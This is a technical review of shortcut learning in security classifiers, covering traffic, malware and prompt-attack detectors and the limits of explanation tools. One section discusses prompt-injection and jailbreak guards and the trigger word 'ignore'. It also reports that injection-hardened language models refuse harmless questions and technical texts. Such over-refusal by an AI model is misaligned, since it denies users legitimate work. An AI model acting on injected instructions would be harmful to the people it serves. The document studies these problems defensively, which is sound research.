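Kitsune is an intrusion detector built from autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress normal data and reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the data is probably unusual. Kitsune calculates 115 features for each network packet and passes them to 12 autoencoders. A final autoencoder uses their results to measure how abnormal the packet is.

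Its developers published a 119-minute recording of the Mirai malware infecting a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices. Arp and colleagues plotted the number of packets over time and found that the traffic volume changes dramatically when the attack starts, after 74 minutes. All normal activity also seems to stop at that moment, which suggests that the recording may combine separate observations.

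The team then built a detector that uses only the number of packets in a 10-second window. It calculates the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of this number during clean traffic and flags any window outside the range

Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets, while Kitsune detected 88.2%.

The result shows that the recording is too easy to justify a complex detector, but the team did not examine which features Kitsune used, so it is not clear that Kitsune relies on packet volume. Volume is also not purely an artefact, because malware that spreads through a network produces extra traffic. However, Arp and colleagues expect a real attack to make up only a tiny part of the traffic, and a detector that needs a sudden change in volume would miss it.

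### Which header fields identify encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of network traffic, but not the headers used to deliver each packet. Researchers train classifiers on these headers and the encrypted bytes to identify the application, VPN activity or malware family behind the traffic. They often record the training data on a few machines, so the classifier can learn to recognise a machine or a single connection instead of the type of traffic.

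Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for such shortcuts in 19 public datasets. They calculated how much each header field reveals about the label, correcting for chance agreement, and then used their knowledge of network protocols to judge the highest-scoring fields. They describe three kinds of likely shortcut.

| Fields | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| IP addresses, port numbers, server name | Which machines and services took part in the recording |
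| Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers, timestamps | Which connection a packet belongs to, because the leading digits often stay the same throughout |
| Window size, time to live, checksum | Mostly the state of the network or the bytes of the header, rather than the application |

The window size is the amount of data a computer will currently accept. To test whether it depends on the network, the team compared two recordings of the same applications, one on a stable 100-megabit connection and one on a slow connection that lost packets. They measured the difference between the recordings with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 2.36 for the window size and about 0.05 for packet length. A classifier that identifies an application by its window size may therefore fail when the user's connection changes.

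The team then hid suspected fields from two classifiers, a decision tree and NetMamba, a neural network pretrained on raw traffic. The next table shows NetMamba's accuracy with the addresses and ports intact, set to zero, or replaced by random values.

| Dataset | Task | Intact | Zero | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | Applications | 94.7% | 92.1% | 91.6% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | Applications | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
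| ISCXVPN2016 | VPN | 88.5% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| SurfsharkVPN | VPN | 96.2% | 94.1% | 91.6% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Malware | 98.0% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Ransomware | Malware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 25.5% |

Accuracy fell in every case, and the decision tree showed the same pattern, but most of the drops were small. Hiding the server name raised accuracy in 8 of the 24 comparisons, although Wang and colleagues write that it also lowered accuracy consistently. Hiding timestamps, sequence numbers or the window size had mixed effects.

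These results do not show that the classifiers would work almost as well without the shortcuts. The team divided the flows (the packets of one connection) within each category, so traffic from one machine could be in both the training and test sets. Hiding the addresses still left other traces of the same machine.

### Testing traffic classifiers on new machines

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed the split as well as the fields. In one experiment, they compared a random split of flows with a split in which no machine opened connections in both the training set and the test set. They tested NetMamba, YaTC (another pretrained network) and a simple linear classifier. The scores are F1 averaged over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

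| Dataset | Classifier | Random split | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN | Linear | 50.2 | 18.9 |
| ISCXVPN | YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 |
| ISCXVPN | NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 |
| USTC-TFC | Linear | 97.8 | 74.1 |
| USTC-TFC | YaTC | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| USTC-TFC | NetMamba | 98.7 | 75.4 |

On ISCXVPN, YaTC's lead over the linear classifier fell from 28 points to 4. Most of the larger network's advantage on this dataset seems to have come from recognising machines better. Some of the drop, however, is due to sampling bias rather than shortcuts. A classifier trained on a few machines has seen little of the normal variation between machines, and the same bias affected Android detectors tested on unfamiliar markets.

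A more controlled experiment varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both the training and test sets. Going from no overlap to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33 points for the linear classifier and 32 for ET-BERT, a pretrained network that classifies single packets. Hiding the hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports cut the gain to about 8 points, so most of it came from these identifiers.

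Individual connections leave traces too. If researchers split a dataset by packet, packets from the same connection can end up in both the training and test sets. On ISCXVPN, splitting by packet gave accuracy 18 points higher than keeping each connection in one set. The gap almost disappeared when the dataset contained only one packet from each connection.

Yu and colleagues also found that hiding one field at a time can be misleading. On ISCXVPN, a classifier that used only the destination port lost 48 points when the split changed from random packets to whole connections. But a classifier that used all the fields lost only 0.1 points when it was retrained without the port, because other fields supplied the same information. Similarly, the Windows detectors relied on signing certificates once the string "QQSV" was no longer useful.

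In another experiment, similar to the one on code authorship, the team set the IP addresses to zero, first in the test data only and then in both the training and test data.

| Classifier and dataset | Original | Zero in test data only | Zero in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |

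YaTC and NetMamba recovered completely after retraining, so they did not need the addresses to score well on this test. They may still rely on other shortcuts. Both originally scored about 24 points higher on this test than on new machines, so the test probably included machines from the training set, and the retrained networks could use other traces of those machines. ET-BERT recovered only partly. It may have depended on the addresses, or the altered packets may have been too different from those in its pretraining data.

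*Shortcut in Generalization* discusses *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, in which Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) reassessed pretrained traffic classifiers and report that they perform poorly without shortcuts. The one exception was Zhao and colleagues' own model, which they designed to extract features from protocol headers, though they doubt that it is simple enough for practical use.

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) examined the VPN dataset on which Yu and colleagues found the largest drops. For several applications, including Torrent and the file-transfer services FTPS, SCP and SFTP, an identifier in the transport layer, the part of the packet that holds the port numbers, was enough to distinguish nearly all the traffic. Some services have standard ports, so this identifier can be a legitimate clue in ordinary traffic, but a classifier that relies on it may not recognise the same service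 on a different port.

### Malicious-prompt classifiers that recognise the dataset

Language models receive instructions as text, called prompts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, the user words a forbidden request so that the model does not refuse it. Developers often use a separate classifier, called a guard, to flag such prompts before the model acts on them.

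Researchers train guards on a combination of public attack datasets and datasets of harmless text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 of these datasets, with 105,000 prompts in total. After two nearly identical datasets were merged, six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones and six both. In the eleven single-class datasets, a classifier can predict the label by recognising the dataset. One of the harmless datasets consists of Enron emails, so a classifier can learn to treat email formatting as a sign that a prompt is safe.

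Fomin's classifiers were linear models that used a language model's internal activations as features. He tested them with ordinary cross-validation, which drew the training and test prompts from the same datasets. He also ran a stricter test, training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the stricter test. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165. Part of this drop may come from pooling the scores of classifiers trained on different data, because their scales may not match.

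Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids that problem. For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared a classifier trained on the same dataset with one that was not. The second classifier's accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points lower. The largest drop was on a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset would not reveal the label. Either the classifier trained on that dataset must have learned more detailed regularities that did not apply elsewhere, or the other datasets contained too few similar attacks.

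To check how easy the datasets are to recognise, Fomin trained another classifier to name the source of a prompt. It was right 96.6% of the time. He then looked for shortcuts among individual features, using a tool that separates a model's activations into features meant to represent one concept each. For feature j, he calculated

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. A value near 1 means the weight is stable whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means at least one dataset is essential to the weight, and a negative value means the weight changes sign, so the feature counts towards the opposite class. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the language model.

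The measure probably also counts some useful features. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in the output of software tools, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. The percentage is therefore the share of features that depend on a particular dataset, which is not quite the same as the share that are artefacts.

### Trigger words

Some words are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and a guard can learn to react to the words themselves. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this called NotInject, which consists of harmless sentences that contain such words, so any alarm is false. To build the test, the paper ranked words by frequency in malicious and harmless datasets, selected those with the largest difference in rank, and had language models write sentences containing them.

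Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five guards on the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words each. They compared the results with those for nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and for the same 113 prompts with the trigger words removed. The table shows the share of prompts that each guard wrongly flagged.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
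|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words had the clearest effect on ProtectAI v2, whose false alarm rate fell by 30 percentage points. Lakera Guard flagged 49 points more of the NotInject prompts than of the ordinary ones, but removing the words lowered its rate by only 11 points, so they explain only a small part of the difference between the first two columns. Lakera Guard must also have reacted to something else in these prompts, perhaps their subject or style. Deepset's rate fell by 0.9 points, which is one prompt out of 113. Deepset and FMOPS also flagged about two thirds of the ordinary prompts, so their main problem is broader than a reaction to a few words.

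Trigger words also differ from the company name in the Windows files because they are part of the attack rather than a trace of how researchers collected the data. Many attacks, for example, tell a model to "ignore" its earlier instructions. The word becomes misleading when the training data contains too few harmless sentences that use it, so the classifier doesn't have to learn to distinguish a command to the model from ordinary use.

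*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports much lower false-alarm rates for several newer guards. Granite was the most affected, flagging 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, while ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged none. These results are not directly comparable with those of the older guards, because many of the newer ones are meant to detect unsafe content in general. A guard that is not very sensitive to prompt injection would raise few false alarms on this test and might also miss real injections.

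NotInject may also miss other causes of false alarms, because its developers built every prompt around trigger words. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that the developers themselves expected NotInject to underestimate the problem on realistic prompts from different fields. Lakera Guard raised many false alarms even after the trigger words were removed, which fits this concern. *CAPTURE* (2025) provides a somewhat more realistic test by placing trigger words in harmless requests that suit a particular application, across six subject areas.

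### Position and trigger words in models trained to resist attacks

Developers can also train the language model itself to resist injections, using examples of attacks and harmless prompts. Its training data is similar to a separate classifier's, and it can pick up similar shortcuts. In many training examples, the attack comes after the legitimate request, so a model can learn to treat whatever comes last as an attack.

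Li and colleagues tested this by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. They used two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on the models Llama 3 and Mistral. With questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without this training, it refused 0.5% of the first and 4% of the second. Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1% of the first and 90% of the second.

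Position may not be the only cause. Many injections also look like an unrelated second task, so the model may have reacted to the change of task. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to vary a question's position without adding another task. They did not run the same test on the five guards, so it is unknown whether those guards have learned to use position.

The trained models also react to security vocabulary. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, collected 61 harmless technical texts with phrases such as "override timeout settings". The original Llama 3 and Mistral models refused none of them. After training with StruQ or SecAlign, they refused between 25% and 71%. Li and Zhao also report a refusal rate of 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, a version trained by Meta. A single refusal among 61 texts would be 1.6%, so that figure must come from different prompts and does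 not show that Meta's version avoids the problem.

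## Tests that expose a shortcut

A random split leaves a collection's artefacts in both the training and the test files, so a developer who suspects a shortcut needs a different test. The most direct one is to run the detector on files from a source that supplied no training data. Accuracy can fall on these files for several reasons, and telling them apart takes further tests on both the dataset and the detector.

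### The cross-source test

The developer collects malware and goodware from several sources, trains one detector on each source, and tests every detector on held-out files from all the sources. In the invented example below, each cell gives the share of malware detected, followed by the share of goodware wrongly flagged.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% / 2% | 97% / 55% | 96% / 60% |
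| B | 93% / 6% | 95% / 4% | 62% / 5% |
| C | 92% / 7% | 91% / 6% | 94% / 5% |

When malware and goodware are equal in number, the detector trained on A is 98% accurate on its own source but only 71% accurate on B. It still finds almost all the malware but flags more than half of the goodware from B. The models that had learned to recognise Windows goodware failed in the same way.

The score of the detector trained on B falls from 95.5% to 78.5% on C. It misses 38% of C's malware but raises almost no extra false alarms, which suggests that C contains kinds of malware that B lacks. The detector trained on C finds 94% of C's malware, so that malware is not unusually hard to detect.

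These patterns suggest a shortcut but don't prove there is one. Goodware also varies between sources, so a detector without any shortcut can raise false alarms on unfamiliar programs. If the shortcut is a mark of malware rather than goodware, the detection rate falls instead.

Changing one class of test files at a time helps to separate the causes of a change in score. *SAGEGAN* (2026), a study of a detector trained only on harmless programs, keeps the harmless test files fixed and replaces the malware with files from one outside collection after another, so any change in the score must come from the malware.

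*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent, and splits the data in several ways to control for the mix of malware. The best classifier's F1 score, averaged over both classes, was 0.932 on a random split, 0.916 when no family of malicious skills appeared in both training and test data, and 0.665 when no source appeared in both. Unfamiliar families therefore explain little of the drop. On new sources, the trained classifiers still caught 94% to 96% of the malicious skills, but the best one's false alarm rate rose from 9% to 62%.

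A score far below chance is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score near chance. Unfamiliar files can reduce a detector to guessing, but they are unlikely to reverse its verdicts, whereas swapping the markets or dates of Android apps did reverse them.

In *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017) trained random forests on header fields from the Windows files of Groups A and B. A drop in accuracy can also come from a badly placed cut-off between malware and goodware, but the AUC in the table does not depend on the cut-off.

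| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 99.5% | 0.999 |
| Group A | Group B | 71.5% | 0.728 |
| Group B | Group B | 82.3% | 0.912 |
| Group B | Group A | 78.9% | 0.968 |

The two cross-source accuracies are only 7 points apart, but the Group B model still ranked the Group A files very well, while the Group A model ranked the Group B files badly. The Group B model's main problem was its cut-off, which can be reset using a small number of labelled files from the new source. Changing the cut-off can't correct the Group A model's poor ranking.

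Duplicates can exaggerate the drop in accuracy when a classifier is tested on later files. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) sorted malware into families and compared random splits with a split by date. Accuracy was 25 points lower on the later files. But the split by date also removed most of the leakage between training and test data, so the difference combines the effects of newer files and reduced leakage.

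A drop in performance, even one with a clear cause, does not identify the feature responsible. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a study of three industrial-network datasets in which F1 fell by up to 30 points between datasets. That study did not directly test whether the classifiers relied on port numbers.

### Windows detectors on six public datasets

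Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, ran a cross-source test on Windows programs. They trained one group of detectors on EMBER and BODMAS, a collection from August 2019 to September 2020. They trained a second group on the same data plus ERMDS, about 107,000 files from 2022 chosen to test detectors against obfuscation (packing and other ways of disguising code).

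Three other collections served only for testing. TRITIUM contains threats found in real use in 2022, INFERNO contains malware made with security testers' tools, and SOREL-20M contains about 20 million files. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, using 384 of EMBER's 2,381 features. The detection rates are for a cut-off that flags 1% of the goodware.

| Test files | AUC without ERMDS | AUC with ERMDS | Detected without ERMDS | Detected with ERMDS |
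|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training datasets | 0.998 | 0.998 | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM | 0.998 | 0.998 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO | 0.977 | 0.984 | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M | 0.949 | 0.654 | 35.5% | 6.0% |
| ERMDS | 0.550 | used in training | 9.4% | used in training |

Adding the obfuscated ERMDS files to the training data hardly changed results on held-out files, but detection on SOREL-20M fell from 35.5% to 6.0%. A developer who tested only on held-out files would have missed this drop. Its size depends on the learning method. The best of 24 detectors found 54.6% of the SOREL-20M malware when trained without ERMDS and 25.4% when trained with it.

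Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) presents this as a trade-off in which training for one kind of threat can weaken a detector elsewhere. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the obfuscated files make each class more varied and so narrow the gap between malware and goodware. The detector may also have learned a shortcut, treating obfuscation as a sign of malware, if obfuscation is more common in the malware of ERMDS than in its goodware. The study does not examine which features changed in importance, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

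The poor result on SOREL-20M is hard to attribute to the age of the files. According to the study's table of datasets, they date from January 2017 to April 2019, before the newest training files, and the detector did well on TRITIUM's files from 2022. The cause could even be the software used to extract features from the programs. SOREL-20M comes with features that its publishers had already extracted, and a detector cannot distinguish a difference in extraction software from a difference in the files.

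The study's F1 scores and its detection rates at a 0.1% false alarm rate are less informative than they seem. The detector trained without ERMDS had an F1 score of 0.837 on ERMDS, although its AUC was close to guessing. That combination is impossible with the 30,229 malicious and 76,662 harmless files listed in the table of datasets. If the table has the two counts reversed, flagging every file would give an F1 of 0.835, so the detector probably did little more than flag every file. For the detection rates, INFERNO has only 1,432 harmless files, so one or two of them determine the cut-off. This may be why the results on INFERNO ranged from 45% to 86%.

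### Splits by malware family

An earlier proposal varied the malware family between training and testing but kept the same data sources. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) wanted harder tests for academic researchers, whose datasets are too small to reveal slight improvements in nearly perfect detectors. They took 10,000 files from each of 184 malware families in VirusShare, and goodware from EMBER. They trained a separate MalConv network on each family and tested each network on all 184 families, which gave a 184 × 184 matrix of detection rates.

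Patel and colleagues made ten easy, ten medium and ten hard splits and tested four detectors on them. For each split, a search program chose ten training families and ten different test families. Every pair had to have a detection rate within 0.05 of a target, which was 0.9 for easy splits, 0.5 for medium ones and 0.25 for hard ones. If the search failed, the program widened the margin by 0.05.

| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
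|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte 6-grams | 94.9% | 79.5% | 66.1% | 58.5% |
| MalConv | 91.1% | 85.9% | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| MalConvGCT, an extended MalConv | 93.3% | 83.4% | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| XGBoost on EMBER features | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but half of the test files seem to be goodware. A detector that labelled every file as goodware would then be 50% accurate, so the lowest figures are more likely to be the share of malware detected.

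The splits based on MalConv were also harder for XGBoost, which uses different features, so some families evidently differ from others in ways that do not depend on one model. When Patel and colleagues trained MalConv on the ten families that generalised worst, it detected almost all the malware in those families and almost none in any other. It had learned to classify unfamiliar files as harmless, the opposite of what the models trained on Windows goodware had learned.

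A family split measures the effect of new malware, so it is a useful control for the cross-source test. It cannot rule out a source shortcut by itself, because all the malware here came from VirusShare and all the goodware from EMBER.

### The source-prediction test

To check whether files reveal where they came from, a developer can train a model, separate from the detector, to predict the source of each file. The files should all belong to one class, such as goodware. Sources often contain different shares of malware, so with mixed classes the model could predict the source by recognising malware. The model should use the same features as the detector, because a trace that those features don't capture can't affect the detector's output.

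The idea comes from image research, where Torralba and Efros introduced it in 2011 as "Name That Dataset". Their classifier picked the right one of 12 datasets 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, according to *Name that manufacturer* (2020). *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with three larger and more varied datasets. A modern neural network was 84.7% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing.

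High accuracy does not show which property a network uses to identify an image's source dataset. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) suspected that such networks recognise an image's original resolution, because resizing leaves slight traces. They gave three trained networks 1,000 artificial textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size typical of the dataset DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp, although the textures depicted nothing. Networks trained only on the distortions caused by resizing were 88% to 89% accurate, slightly better than networks trained on the images themselves.

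For security data, a low-level trace of this kind is what the test should find. A more likely error is to mistake real behaviour for an artefact, because two malware collections may contain different families, and a model can then predict the source from that behaviour. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (2020) suggests a control. It predicted which of 17 collections a brain scan came from with over 70% accuracy, and compared this with a prediction from the patients' age and sex, which could not explain the result. A malware researcher could similarly predict the source from family labels first, and look for artefacts only if the full set of features does much better.

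Success in recognising the source also does not show that a detector uses it. If every source has the same share of malicious samples, knowing the source does not help to predict the label. The result is most worrying when the sources are easy to recognise and differ in their share of malicious samples, as in the prompt datasets that contained only one class.

### The weak-baseline test

An easier check is to compare the full detector with a one-line rule, or a simple model trained on a handful of features, that lacks the information detection should need. If the two perform almost equally well on the same test data, a detector can do well on that test without learning what the full detector was designed to learn. The packet-counting rule that outperformed Kitsune is one example.

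In their header study, Raff and colleagues trained decision trees on 115 header fields, without the code or the import table. One version was 99.1% accurate on the Group A test files, compared with 99.6% for the n-gram model that used whole files. The header alone therefore provided 99% of the improvement over guessing, which would be 50% accurate. On Group B, the same trees were 69.9% accurate.

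The fields that a baseline relies on can suggest where to look next. For trees trained on Group B, the most important field was a flag that marks a file as a library rather than a program, the second was the size of the signing certificate, and the third was a compatibility flag that Microsoft's linker sets by default. None of these describes malicious behaviour. Raff and colleagues found that a neural network trained on the raw header bytes relied on many of the same fields, and they considered this reassuring. But two models trained on the same files can also rely on the same fields because both have learned the same artefact.

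A good baseline score does not prove that there is a shortcut, because some real signs of malice are simple. It is also weak evidence about the larger model, which may reach the same score using different features. A poor baseline score does not rule out an artefact either, since the artefact may consist of many weak traces that only a complex model can combine.

### The intervention test

The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected artefact and nothing else. For example, a developer who suspects a compiler trace can rebuild harmless open-source programs with a different compiler and score both versions. If f(xᵢ) is the detector's score for program i and xᵢ′ is the altered version, the mean change over n programs is

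Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

Rebuilt programs still do the same things, so a large change in the detector's results means it responds to something the rebuild altered. Rebuilding would be a useful test of the string "QQSV" that Mohammed and Zhang found.

It is hard to change only one thing in a test. Rebuilding a released program also removes its signing certificate and may change its libraries. Suppose the mean malware score is 0.08 for the signed originals, 0.15 after a rebuild with the original compiler and settings, and 0.45 after a rebuild with another compiler. The change of compiler then accounts for only 0.30 of the 0.37 increase.

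*Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) compiled 50 harmless and 50 malicious C programs with the same compiler and settings, so a classifier could not use them to tell the classes apart. Compiling each program again with a different compiler would turn such a collection into an intervention test.

A small change in the score is harder to interpret. Other features may carry the same information, as they did when a traffic classifier lost the destination port. A small change in probability can also hide a large change in the evidence. If the log-odds of malware rise from −8 to −5, the probability rises only from 0.03% to 0.67%, but the same shift would change the verdict on a borderline file. A large change can also mislead if the altered file is unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the classifiers on altered files tests for this, and in the code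 authorship experiment it restored most of the lost accuracy.

### Finding candidates before testing them

An intervention needs a suspect, and an analyst may not think of the right one. UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the search as well as the test. Their main experiment used pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method works in four steps:

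1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as an expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false. It proposed 625, of which 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty expressions.
2. A statistical test keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. The ten highest-scoring patterns went forward.
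3. The program looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often there, the pattern remains a suspect.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than a set minimum and the fall is statistically significant.

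For instance, removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability BERT gave "follows from the first" by 15 percentage points. The last step can also reject every candidate. In a separate experiment on film reviews, patterns of words expressing praise or criticism predicted the label well, but none of the 13 that Ravuru and Srivastava could test passed. Presumably the rewritten reviews expressed the same opinion in other words, and the classifier recognised it.

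A classifier may use a pattern even if the pattern fails the test. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the test on both BERT and RoBERTa, although the reported fall in probability was 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed on BERT. The fall was apparently not statistically significant, probably because the pattern occurs in only 1% of the contradictions.

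In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, six did not preserve the correct label. When several suspect patterns occurred together, the language model removed them all at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of each one.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK only on text. Its search for candidates should transfer fairly easily to malware, because "the file contains QQSV" is already a true-or-false expression. The rewriting step is harder to transfer. A language model can rephrase a sentence, but replacing bytes in a compiled program may break it, and rebuilding the program requires source code that researchers rarely have for the files they collect.

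## Explanation tools and their limits

In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, a language model proposes the features to test. For malware detectors, researchers more often look for suspect features with an explanation tool, which ranks a trained model's features by importance. The ranking may come from the weights of a linear model, from an attribution method such as SHAP, or from a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate the detector. All of these have trouble with features that occur together, which are common in program files because one compiler, installer or certificate leaves many traces.

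### Weights under L1 and elastic-net penalties

A linear model's weights already show how much each feature adds to the score. But when two features always occur together, the training data cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. Suppose two byte n-grams come from the same kind of certificate, so every file contains both or neither, and their best combined weight is 3. Any two weights that add up to 3 produce the same scores and loss, and only the regularisation penalty can differ.

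| Weights | L1 penalty (sum of absolute values) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 and −2 | 7 | 29 |

The L1 penalty is the same for the first three rows, so which one is chosen depends on details of the training software. A program that starts from zero and adjusts one weight at a time will usually put all the weight on the n-gram it reaches first. If the two n-grams differ in a few files, L1 tends to keep the one that fits the training data slightly better, and a different random sample can reverse the choice. The elastic net's second penalty, the sum of squares, is smallest when the weights are equal, so both n-grams get a weight of 1.5.

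With L1, a weight of zero therefore does not mean that a feature is uninformative. If a developer removes the n-gram with weight 3 and retrains, the other one can take over its whole weight. The elastic net spreads weight across correlated features, so if 20 n-grams come from the same certificate, each gets only 0.15. A list sorted by weight places them below a single behavioural feature with a weight of 0.5, although their combined weight is six times as large. An analyst can correct for this by grouping features that occur in the same files and adding up their weights.

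### SHAP and the Shapley formula

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) works with any model, including those without fixed weights. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the detector's output for one file and its average output. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

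There are d features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain feature i. The value v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when feature i also becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The result is the average effect of feature i over all orderings.

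In an invented example, a detector checks only whether a file has a signing certificate. It outputs a malware score of 0.1 if there is one and 0.9 if there is not. Half of all files have a certificate, so the average score is 0.5. The dataset also records whether a file contains a certain installer message. The detector ignores this message, but 80% of the files that contain it have a certificate. For a file with both features, the four values are:

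- v(nothing known) = 0.5
- v(certificate) = 0.1
- v(message) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
- v(both) = 0.1

Two features have two orderings, each with a weight of ½:

φ(certificate) = ½(0.1 − 0.5) + ½(0.1 − 0.26) = −0.28

φ(message) = ½(0.26 − 0.5) + ½(0.1 − 0.1) = −0.12

The two values add up to −0.40, the difference between this file's score and the average. The message receives 30% of the credit, although the detector does not use it, because files with this message are more likely to have a certificate.

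This version is called conditional SHAP. Interventional SHAP instead fills in the unknown features with values from other files, regardless of the known features' values. In the example, v(message) is then 0.5, so the method assigns 0 to the message and the full −0.40 to the certificate, which is correct. But the detector has to score artificial combinations, such as the header of one program with the imports of another, and its output for files that could not exist may reveal little about how it treats real ones.

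### A critique of SHAP for malware detection

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove general versions of these results in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* Under conditional SHAP, a feature the detector ignores receives credit whenever it changes the expected contribution of a feature the detector uses. Whether this credit is positive or negative depends on the dataset. If only 30% of the files with the installer message had a certificate, v(message) would be 0.66, and the message would receive +0.08 and appear to indicate malware, although the detector had not changed. When m features carry exactly the same information and the detector uses one, each receives 1/m of the credit.

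The team measured how strongly real features depend on each other in three public datasets of PE files: EMBER's 2018 edition, EMBER2024 and BODMAS. In EMBER 2018 and BODMAS, the most strongly correlated feature groups were the byte frequencies, the strings and the measures of randomness. For EMBER2024, the team instead measured how much two groups reveal about the label together beyond what each reveals alone. The largest values, about 0.2 bits, were among the header, the imports, the certificate data and the table that locates such parts in the file. Because the measures differ, the results do not show which dataset has the strongest dependence.

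The team then tested the effect of redundancy on EMBER by adding exact copies of existing features. With 20 features and one copy of each, the total SHAP credit of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06 for LightGBM, a loss of 49.5%, close to the 50% the formula predicts. The copies received 2.26, and detection performance stayed the same. When the team varied the number of copies up to 100, the originals lost an average of 45% of their credit with LightGBM and 38% with XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% of their credit and others briefly gaining some.

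Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they explain the results by how the two learning methods choose between identical features when building trees. This implies that they retrained the detectors with the copies included. A retrained detector may use the copies, in which case SHAP correctly assigns them importance. The experiment therefore shows that a feature's rank depends on how many versions of it the dataset contains. The claim that SHAP assigns importance to features a detector does not use rests on the proof, which applies only to the conditional version of SHAP.

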